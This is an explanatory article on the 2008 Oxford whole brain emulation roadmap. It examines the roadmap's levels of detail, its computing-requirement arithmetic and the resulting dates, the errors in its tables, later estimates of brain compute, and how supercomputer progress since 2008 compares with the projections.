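# When would whole brain emulation arrive? Estimates from the late 2000s and how they have held up

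## What brain emulation is and what the 2008 Oxford roadmap tried to estimate

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, is a proposed way of running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave in essentially the same way as the original, with the same memories and skills. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or a mouse brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons (nerve cells) and perhaps a million billion (10¹⁵) synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another.

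Several early writers on the risks of AI cared about the date of emulation because they thought human-level AI might first arrive this way. The main attempt of the late 2000s to estimate that date was *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The roadmap, as it is still known, asked what emulation would require and when the means might exist. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was unusually well suited to forecasting. They wrote that there was no clear measure of how far AI was from success, whereas with emulation one could at least estimate how much there was to scan, store and compute, and compare that with what existing machines could do.

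### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

Scanning means chemically preserving a brain's structure, cutting the brain into pieces thin enough to image, and imaging all of it in enough detail to show the smallest parts that matter for emulation. This process destroys the brain. Non-destructive methods looked much harder in 2008 and are not part of the roadmap's main scenario.

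Translation starts with software that cleans up the images, traces each neuron from one slice to the next, finds the synapses and identifies each cell's type. The software must also estimate quantities that the images may not show, such as how strongly a synapse affects the receiving cell. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this estimation was the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan.

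Running the model requires memory to store it, processors to update it and fast links between the processors. In the long run, it also requires a simulated or robotic body and an environment for that body to act in. People deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days, and an emulated person presumably would too.

Some of this is much easier to forecast than the rest. Computers improve because a mass market pays for them, whether or not anyone wants an emulation. Microscopy and brain modelling depend on research budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom judged progress hardest to predict for a few tasks that had few researchers and little commercial demand, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and inferring a cell's function from its image.

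### What makes a model an emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom use it for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, while a simulation, in their sense, need only match the outward results.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or lack it, and would answer accordingly.

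The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. A system in state x(t) at time t, with input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its rule F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

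Brains probably fail this test as stated. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between two systems can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Under this standard, an emulated person would act next week in a way the original might well have acted, though not exactly as the original does.

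According to the roadmap, building a brain emulation requires rather little understanding of the mind as a whole. It requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. If rhythmic firing across the brain turns out to be important for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm without anyone having programmed it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language well can do that without understanding the program.

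Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the claim has limits. Researchers must know which properties of a cell are worth recording, and enough about healthy brain activity to notice when the model is wrong. Still, the forecast depends on the claim being roughly right, because one can at least plot trends in the cost of measurement and computing, but nobody can put a date on understanding the mind.

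### The workshop and the "falsifiable design"

The idea had existed in technical form for about twenty years. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) had popularised it with a scene in which a robot surgeon's hand scans the first few millimetres of a patient's exposed brain, as recounted in *Pattern Identity*. Merkle did the first careful engineering analysis in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), and judged a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections to be "only a few decades away". Hanson then asked how workers who could copy themselves would affect an economy.

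Merkle and Hanson both attended the workshop behind the roadmap, which the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007), the event's web page, lists experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology; Sandberg and Bostrom add nanotechnology. They thank thirteen participants by name, including Bruce McCormick, who had developed a microscope that slices and images tissue in one motion, John Fiala, who studied the three-dimensional structure of synapses, and Robert Freitas, who wrote about medical nanotechnology. Philosophers also attended, but the workshop avoided questions of mind, identity, ethics, and social and economic consequences, on the grounds that these would be easier to discuss once people understood the brain better.

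Participants received a white paper before the workshop. The published roadmap combines that paper with their additions and calls itself a first draft. The Carboncopies Foundation (2019), which promotes emulation, later announced a meeting of some of the original participants to start updating and correcting it.

Sandberg and Bostrom knew that discussion of a technology nobody can build yet easily becomes careless, so they adopted a standard from *Falsifiable design*, a blog post by the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2007). Szabo started from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe a device well enough for another engineer to build it. No description of a far-off technology can meet that standard, so Szabo proposed a weaker one. The description should be good enough to start a research programme that would either lead to the device or show that it probably cannot work. The designers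 must list the assumptions that no laboratory has tested, map the uncertainties, and propose experiments to reduce them. Szabo thought a proposal without these deserved no weight in any important decision.

The roadmap meets much of this demand. Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions, such as that a computer can in principle calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and that emulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough. They rate each biological complication for how likely it is to matter and how serious a problem it would be. The ratings range from undiscovered neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons), which are "very likely" to matter but a minor problem, to quantum computation in the brain, which is "very unlikely" to matter but would be a profound one. They also suggest experiments, such as imaging a piece of nervous system whose workings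 are already known and checking whether anyone can deduce those workings from the images. However, the ratings are informal and verbal, and it is hard to assign a probability to a phrase like "somewhat likely", whereas Szabo wanted uncertainties described well enough for outsiders to do so.

### Levels of detail and degrees of success

A date for emulation means little unless we know how detailed the model has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom use an eleven-step scale of detail, adapted from one that Fiala introduced at the workshop.

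| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Voltages, currents, ion channels and ion concentrations inside each neuron |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
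| 7 | The same, plus proteins and gene activity |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

A level 4 model is a spiking model. In the simplest kind, each neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and, when the sum passes a threshold, fires a brief pulse called a spike. The model tracks when each neuron fires and how strong each synapse is at that moment, but represents little of what happens inside the cell.

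Emulations at level 5 usually use a compartment model, which divides each neuron into many short segments and treats each segment as a small electrical circuit. The cell membrane is modeled as a capacitor and the ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) as variable resistors. The computer then calculates the voltage and currents in each segment. The argument for this level of detail is that a neuron's branches seem to do some computing of their own, which a model of the cell as a single point may be unable to reproduce.

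Level 6 adds chemistry. Some signalling chemicals can switch a whole circuit from one pattern of firing to another, and about 200 chemical species are involved in strengthening and weakening synapses. By the roadmap's rough count, a level 6 model of a human brain has to store 10¹⁸ quantities, a hundred times as many as at level 5.

Levels lower in the table need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Physicists know quite well how molecules interact, but nobody can write down what a region of the cortex computes.

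Sandberg and Bostrom measure success on a separate scale. It begins with a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. A *functional* emulation produces basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A *species-generic* emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. An *individual* emulation resembles the brain it came from more than any other brain, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. If the brain belonged to a familiar animal, people should be able to recognise it. Sandberg and Bostrom also list further criteria, including consciousness and survival as the same person, but mostly leave them aside.

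"Whole brain" is a loose term. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also distinguish the minimum requirements for an emulation from its accuracy, since a model could have all the right kinds of parts and still reproduce the original's behavior poorly.

### Scale separation

The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, one can summarise what happens without changing how the brain behaves. Computers have this property, so an emulator for an old machine can copy its bits and instructions and ignore the electric currents, which affect the result only through the bits. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies keep altering the large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also calculating the small-scale flow.

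In the brain, the break might come at the synapse, if a simple rule for the synapse's strength could replace the underlying chemistry. It might also come slightly lower, between individual molecules and their average concentrations. If there were no break, emulation would fail, because events at level 8 would keep causing errors in a model at level 5, and adding level 8 would only move the problem further down. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that demonstrating this would show emulation to be infeasible. They think a model of every atom would probably work, but it would need so much computing power that this is little comfort.

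They cite a finding that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. Small disturbances can evidently grow into differences in behaviour. This is a problem for models at levels 1 to 3, which don't represent individual neurons, but less of one for models at level 4 and above, which include every neuron. Researchers could settle which level is needed by modelling the same piece of tissue at several levels and seeing where extra detail stops making a difference. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved.

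### The poll

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a model somewhere from level 4 to level 6, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala held that capturing an individual brain would require at least level 4, and that capturing all the effects of ion channels and cell chemistry would probably require level 6 or finer.

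For levels 4 to 6, the consensus was that a scan would need voxels (the smallest volumes it records) of 5×5×50 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so a 5-nanometre grid puts about ten points across each one.

This poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom give neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered. If only the thirteen named participants answered, the four dissenters were nearly a third of them, and "consensus" overstates the agreement. The participants had also accepted an invitation to discuss how to make emulation happen, and some have stayed involved since. Sandberg co-chaired Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), where Kenneth Hayworth, Randal Koene and Todd Huffman, who had all attended the 2007 workshop, gave talks. Neuroscientists who thought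 emulation was hopeless had little reason to attend either event.

The poll records where a group of informed and mostly sympathetic people thought it sensible to start planning, though some favored a higher level and others a lower one. Even a larger poll could not have shown that level 5 is enough, because nobody had built a model that could test this.

### How the roadmap arrives at a date

To get a date, Sandberg and Bostrom first fix a level. They count the things that a model at that level has to track, and estimate how much memory each one takes and how often the computer must update it. This gives a requirement in storage and in calculations per second. Then they take the historical trend in what a fixed sum of money buys and extend it until it meets the requirement. For a technology that improves at a steady exponential rate, the method amounts to

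years to wait = D × log₁₀(R / C)

where R is the requirement, C is what the budget buys today, and D is the "decade time", the number of years in which the technology improves tenfold. If a model needs a thousand times what the money buys now, and D is five years, the wait is fifteen years.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the count, a count that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only one decade time, or roughly five years. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom were content with very rough counts. A budget of $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the date forward by three decade times. But going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies their processing requirement by ten million, which delays the date by decades.

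So the four dissenters matter more than any error in the counting. Each date in the roadmap's tables is the earliest year in which a computer at a given price could hold or run a model at a given level, if the trend continues. For that date to apply to an emulation, the level must also be the right one. The tables do not cover scanning the brain or translating the scan into a model, and an emulation can arrive no sooner than the slowest of the three capabilities.

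Sandberg and Bostrom therefore give no single arrival date, and no probability for one. The closest they come is a conditional conclusion, which they call rough, that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough. They expected large-scale emulation to be limited by the computing power needed to run a model in real time and by money for large scanning facilities. If they were right, the computing trends deserve most of the attention.

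## Dates derived from computing trends

Sandberg and Bostrom present their dates in two tables, one for the memory an emulation needs and one for the processing power. The memory requirement is easier to meet, so processing usually sets the date. They measure processing power in FLOPS, floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. The processing table assumes the emulation runs in real time, so a second of the emulated person's life takes a second on the computer.

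The tables contain several slips. Most of them hardly matter, but one makes the earliest dates look a hundred times cheaper than they are.

### Counting the operations

The processing requirement is the number of parts the model tracks, multiplied by the number of operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates needed per second.

For level 5, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ compartments each, or 10¹⁵ in total. Updating one compartment takes about 1,000 operations. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the computer has to update each compartment 10,000 times a second. The product, 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴, is 10²² FLOPS.

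For level 6, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumes ten times as many compartments and about a hundred chemicals in each, which gives 10¹⁸ concentrations to track. The computation per update and the number of updates per second stay the same, so the computing requirement rises to 10²⁵ FLOPS.

The level 4 estimate counts 10¹⁵ synapses. Each takes ten operations a thousand times a second, because the timing of spikes may matter to within about a millisecond, so together they need about 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The neurons add very little to this total. A simple spiking neuron takes about 13 operations per millisecond, so 10¹¹ of them need only about 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

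The level 4 numbers multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, but the table has 10¹⁸. Sandberg and Bostrom give no reason for the difference, and their memory table uses the same 10¹⁵ synapses, so 10¹⁸ looks like a mistake. Correcting it delays the level 4 dates by the time a tenfold increase takes, which is 6.4 or 3.7 years depending on the trend.

The level 5 estimate may instead be too high. Its figure of 1,000 operations resembles an estimate by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that the standard equations for a neuron's ion currents take 1,200 operations per millisecond. The table also labels its figure "per ms", but multiplies it by 10,000 steps a second instead of 1,000 milliseconds. If 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond, level 5 needs 10²¹ FLOPS.

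An appendix to the roadmap repeats the calculation with Izhikevich's 1,200 operations and gets 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, because it leaves out the conversion from milliseconds to seconds. With the conversion, the answer is 1.2 × 10²¹. The memory figure in the same row is too high by a factor of 10¹¹, apparently because the calculation counts the neurons twice.

With both corrections, level 5 needs a hundred times as much processing as level 4, rather than the ten thousand times in the printed table. For anyone unsure which level is right, the two possible dates are then two decade times (the time computing takes to improve tenfold) apart instead of four.

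Sandberg and Bostrom describe two simulations that offer a rough check, although they do not use them this way. In 2006, a team simulated 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer rated at 11.5 trillion FLOPS. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to calculate. Scaling this up to 10¹⁵ synapses in real time gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPS. In 2007, another team simulated 8 million simple spiking neurons with about 50 billion synapses on 4,096 Blue Gene processors, at a tenth of real-time speed. If those processors were as fast as those in the other Blue Gene machines that the roadmap lists, the same scaling gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

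Both results fall between the printed figure and the corrected one. They are crude, since six compartments is far fewer than 10⁴ and the second model's neurons fired rarely. Still, they suggest that the table is about right for the kind of models people were already running, though they cannot show whether such models capture enough of the brain.

In the memory table, a level 4 model stores eight bytes per synapse, half of them to record what connects to what, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. Level 5 needs 10,000 terabytes and level 6 a million. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 4.8 years.

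### From operations to years

Sandberg and Bostrom use two trends for the price of processing and call one cautious and the other optimistic.

The cautious trend follows ordinary off-the-shelf computers. Over several decades of data, the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought, after inflation, rose tenfold every 5.6 years. FLOPS had grown slightly more slowly than instructions, so the formula includes a correction of 0.88. If t is the year, then

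MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) / 5.6)

where one MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The correction stretches the decade time from 5.6 years to 6.4.

The optimistic trend follows the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, whose performance rose tenfold every 3.7 years from 1993 to 2008. For a starting price Sandberg and Bostrom use Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that led the list in June 2008. It delivered 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS and cost about $100 million, which works out at 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar:

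MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

On the commodity trend, $1 million would buy enough computing power for level 4 in late 2042. The printed requirement is 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² MFLOPS, which on that budget is 10⁶ MFLOPS per dollar. A dollar bought 2.33 MFLOPS in 2007, so performance per dollar has to improve by a factor of about 429,000, or 10^5.63. At 6.36 years per tenfold improvement, that takes 35.8 years from 2007.

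The other dates come from the same procedure. The table below has the years as printed.

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Memory date | Processing (FLOPS) | Commodity date | Supercomputer date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

At level 5, the two processing dates are 35 years apart. Most of the gap comes from the slopes of the trends, and the rest comes mainly from the budgets, which are not really the same. The starting prices contribute little, because by the commodity formula a dollar bought 3.3 MFLOPS in 2008, so Roadrunner was only about three times better value.

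The supercomputer slope has its own weakness because the Top500 does not list prices. Sandberg and Bostrom measured growth in the machines' total performance and treated it as growth in performance per dollar. This works only if a leading supercomputer costs about the same every year. They think performance grew so fast partly because newer machines had more processors, but extra processors cost money. If budgets were rising, performance per dollar took longer than 3.7 years to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the price formula is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in any year, but their dates do not reflect this uncertainty.

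### The column headed "$1 million"

The roadmap's commodity processing column shows the earliest year in which $1 million buys enough computing. The roadmap describes its supercomputer processing column the same way, but that column is based on a machine that costs $100 million.

At 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar, a million dollars bought about 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, which is almost exactly five tenfold improvements away, or 18.5 years at 3.7 years each. The formula therefore gives 2026, but the table has 2019. With $100 million, the formula gives 2019, 2033 and 2044 for the three levels, exactly as printed. The row for level 3, which needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, also suggests the larger budget, since its supercomputer date is 2008 and the footnote names Roadrunner.

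A third formula in the same appendix supports the later dates. It tracks the performance of the last-place machine on the Top500, which in 2008 cost about $10 million and ran at about 9 × 10¹² FLOPS. The formula is printed in FLOPS, but the number only makes sense in MFLOPS. Performance at this rank grows tenfold every 3.92 years, so a last-place machine reaches level 4 in 2027 and level 5 in 2043.

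The mislabelled column also causes an error in the advice on larger budgets. For a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to subtract 19.1 years from the commodity dates and 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which is three decade times in each case. But the supercomputer column already assumes $100 million, so raising the budget to $1 billion saves only one decade time, or 3.7 years.

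Following the printed advice for level 4 means subtracting 11.1 years from 2019, which gives 2008. A billion dollars that year would have bought ten Roadrunner supercomputers, which together had a hundredth of the necessary computing power.

The next table applies the two formulas to consistent budgets, using the printed requirements.

| Level | Commodity, $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
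|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2023 | 2026 | 2019 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2049 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2068 | 2052 | 2044 | 2041 |

### What "before mid-century" requires

Sandberg and Bostrom base their rough mid-century conclusion for level 5 on the processing table. The conclusion holds at all three budgets on the supercomputer trend, but on the commodity trend it holds only for a $1 billion project, by a margin of a few months.

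If the model has to include the cell's chemistry (level 6), the commodity trend gives no date before 2068. The supercomputer trend gives an earlier date, but only for buyers who can spend about $5 million or more. The workshop's consensus covered levels 4 to 6, so the conclusion applies to the middle of that range but not to level 6, the most demanding.

A single date per cell also hides how uncertain the slopes are. Sandberg and Bostrom divided their commodity data into twenty-year stretches and found decade times from 3.5 to 8.7 years, with the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s. They give this range as a 95% confidence interval in the formula, although their statistical test on the full data gave a much narrower one, 5.3 to 5.9 years. If the wide range is right, the billion-dollar date for level 5, 2049 in the table, could be anywhere from 2033 to 2072.

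They also had a direct measurement of FLOPS per dollar, from computers tested with Linpack, a standard floating-point benchmark. It gave a decade time of 7.7 years, longer than the 6.4 they used, but it covered fewer machines and was noisier. With a decade time of 7.7 years, the billion-dollar date moves to 2058, and the commodity trend no longer supports "before mid-century".

### Reasons the dates might move

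All of these dates assume that the trends last for decades. In its roadmap, the semiconductor industry was fairly confident about the years up to 2016 and listed the research problems to solve by 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study which found that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and estimated that existing technology would reach its limit between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. That range covers level 4, but the printed requirement for level 5 exceeds it, so the level 5 dates depend on a successor to the silicon chip, or at least on much better cooling.

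The same study estimated that five to eight trillion FLOPS for every dollar spent per year was achievable, including purchase and running costs. At that price, a level 4 emulation, at the printed figure of 10¹⁸ FLOPS, would cost between $125,000 and $200,000 a year, and a level 5 emulation between $1.25 billion and $2 billion. The hardware for a level 5 emulation could therefore exist long before anyone wanted to pay for more than one or two such emulations.

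Sandberg and Bostrom were not very worried that growth in computing power would stop when silicon reached its limits. Computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits without slowing down, and companies with a lot to lose would spend heavily to keep that growth going. They listed possible successors to silicon, including superconducting, optical and molecular devices. They thought growth was more likely to end for economic reasons, such as weaker demand or the rising cost of factories. Consumers might also start to prefer low power consumption to speed, which would be bad for emulation.

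Better algorithms could bring the dates forward. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed no improvement in algorithms, but Izhikevich had published a simplified neuron model that reproduces as many firing patterns as the full ion-current equations with about a hundredth of the computation. If shortcuts like this work for emulation, the dates move forward by the time computing takes to improve a hundredfold. Whether they work depends on how much the details inside the cell affect the exact timing of spikes, which is the scale separation question again.

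Specialised hardware might also help. A study of climate modelling found that custom versions of simple embedded chips would cut costs by a factor of 24 to 34. Some people argued in 2008 that graphics processors already delivered a billion FLOPS for about 20 cents, nearly 500 times better value than Roadrunner. If emulation software could use such chips fully, the supercomputer dates would be ten years earlier.

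An emulation could also arrive earlier if it ran slowly. Most large simulations of the time ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than a real brain. Accepting a thousandfold slowdown has the same effect on the date as a thousandfold larger budget, but one day of the emulated person's life would then take almost three years. That might be enough for a proof of concept, but not for most of the economic uses that made people care about the date.

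### Smaller brains

If the processing requirement rises in proportion to the number of synapses, smaller brains could be emulated earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom put the macaque at 14% of the human number of synapses, the cat at 3%, the rat at 0.26% and the mouse at 0.1%. Going from a mouse to a human would therefore take three tenfold increases in computing power, or 19 years on the commodity trend and 11 on the supercomputer trend. Going from a macaque to a human would take only five years on the commodity trend and three on the supercomputer trend.

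This is the source of the claim that emulations of simple mammals would be possible one to two decades before those of humans. If computers improve slowly, more years pass between the first mouse emulation and the first human one, which gives more advance warning. On the optimistic trend, both arrive sooner and there is less time to react. A level 5 mouse emulation would have been affordable for $100 million in 2022, and a human one in 2033.

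The figures for invertebrates contain another error. Sandberg and Bostrom put emulation of the honey bee, with 950,000 neurons, 51 or 30 years ahead of human emulation, and that of the sea slug *Aplysia*, with 20,000 neurons, 61 or 36 years ahead. These leads fit animals with 950 and 20 neurons, so they seem to have dropped three zeros from each count. If the requirement scales with the number of neurons, the bee's lead is about 32 or 19 years and the slug's about 43 or 25.

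Their conclusion that both animals were within reach in 2008 still holds for spiking models, at least on a supercomputer. It does not hold for a level 5 bee, for which the corrected supercomputer date is about 2015 and the date for $1 million of commodity hardware is 2036.

### How readers misread the dates

The two tables, three trends and a wrong label made misunderstandings likely. A draft essay on AI timelines that circulated online in 2011 reported that computers would be able to emulate a brain at level 4 by 2019 and at level 6, which includes metabolites and neurotransmitters, by 2029. The second date comes from the memory table. It is the year when the roadmap expected a million dollars to buy enough memory to store a level 6 model, but the computer would be far too slow to run it.

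A commenter pointed out that the processing dates for levels 5 and 6 were 2033 and 2044. This correction was an improvement, but it gave only the optimistic half of the forecast. The commenter did not mention that those dates assume a supercomputer in the $100 million class, or that the dates for commodity computers are 2068 and 2087.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, presents the dates more carefully by giving both columns, but it repeats the "$1 million" label for the supercomputer dates. A reader who relies on it would still expect a level 5 computer for a million dollars in 2033, eight years earlier than the formula gives.

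### How much computing a brain does

Sandberg and Bostrom also collected earlier estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, according to AI Impacts. The commodity formula implies that a million dollars could already buy the lowest of these capacities in 2007 and would buy the highest in 2106.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Moravec and Merkle estimated how much computing a machine needs to do the job of the retina, which engineers understand fairly well. They then scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Most others multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the firing rate, and got between about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that individual protein molecules might count as computing elements, which leads to 10²³. The figure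 of 10²⁸ assumes that the brain computes with microtubules, structural tubes inside cells, switching every nanosecond.

Estimates for memory vary even more. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments that people learn and retain about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, or less than 200 megabytes. A level 4 emulation needs about forty million times as much, because it has to store the synapses whether or not they hold anything the person could recall. At the other extreme, one paper proposed 10⁸⁴³² bits, which Sandberg and Bostrom point out is far more than any material object can physically contain.

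The fullest later study is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts, Sandberg and Hanson among them, and compared four methods:

- Count the FLOPS needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks.
- Find a part of the brain whose function existing software can approximate, such as the retina or visual cortex, and scale up.
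- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for computing to set an upper limit.
- Infer capacity from how much information the brain's parts send each other.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggested that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPS was enough. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not sufficient, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He described the evidence as far from conclusive and warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

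These figures are much lower than the roadmap's, but Carlsmith was estimating something different. He asked how much computing would let a machine perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Such a machine doesn't need anyone's memories or parts that correspond to neurons. An emulation has to simulate biological detail whether or not that detail helps with the task. One could consistently believe that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough for human-level AI and that emulating a person takes 10²².

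If 10¹⁵ FLOPS were enough for an emulation, Roadrunner would have been fast enough to run one in the year the roadmap came out, but nobody would have known what software to run. Carlsmith likewise cautions that the right software for AI may be very hard to create, so having enough hardware does not mean that human-level systems are close.

More recent work has mostly built on this estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100, to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. Its estimate allows for a factor of 100 either way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵. Both rest on the same source, so their agreement adds no independent support.

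AI Impacts compared the brain with computers on a measure of communication, the number of links in a network that a machine can follow each second. If brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers, a brain performs between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. There is no particular reason to expect the ratios to match, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether they do.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) derives a figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for the entire human brain from an estimate of how much information it stores. This figure is between the printed and corrected values for level 4. The same method puts a mouse brain four orders of magnitude below a human one, compared with three in the roadmap. If four is right, emulating a mouse becomes affordable earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom thought, and the difference is the time it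 takes computing power per dollar to grow tenfold.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses the computing power of whole civilisations in numbers of brains, uses 10¹⁶ FLOPS per brain, with a plausible range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It says that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer". It also warns that its unit is meant only for comparison, and that an emulation would also have structural and data requirements.

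Nearly two decades of further estimates have narrowed the range that people use for AI but have done little to narrow the range for emulation. A level 5 model still requires 10²¹ or 10²² FLOPS, as it did in 2008, because the requirement depends on the number of compartments and the computation needed to update them. These estimates also count only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would keep up with processors, but Sandberg and Bostrom had already seen signs that they might not. In their data, the amount of memory a dollar bought grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while the time needed to read from it took 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. An emulation has to read and change most of its memory at every step, so a computer with enough FLOPS could still spend much of its time waiting for data.

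## What computers have delivered since 2008

On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, a $100 million machine should have reached 10¹⁸ FLOPS (one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops) in 2019. The roadmap gives that speed as the requirement for a level 4 model. The Top500 lists, which rank machines by their Linpack speed in 64-bit arithmetic, show how accurate the projection was.

### The fastest machines

In June 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass an exaflop. It was also the first American system to do so, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025). HPE (2025), which built Frontier, reports that its machines ranked first on eight consecutive lists up to November 2025, which fits the June 2022 date.

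The projection was therefore three years early, a small error for a forecast made eleven years ahead, but it has been much less accurate since. The fastest machine in 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If the top speed had kept growing tenfold every 3.7 years from Roadrunner's petaflop in 2008, it would have reached about 75 exaflops by June 2026, 34 times LineShine's speed. It actually grew tenfold every 5.4 years on average over those eighteen years.

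The gap is wider lower down the list. The 500th-place machine in November 2026 ran at 2.857 petaflops, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The roadmap's formula for the last-place machine gives about 350 petaflops for that year. Performance at this rank has taken about 7.4 years to grow tenfold, compared with 3.9 years in the formula. At the slower rate, a last-place machine would reach an exaflop around 2045 instead of 2027.

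The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008, the year the roadmap came out, and links it to the end of Dennard scaling. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. When that stopped, computers had to get faster mainly by adding processors, which cost money and use electricity. By the end of 2020 the growth curve was visibly flattening, as TOP500 (2020) acknowledged.

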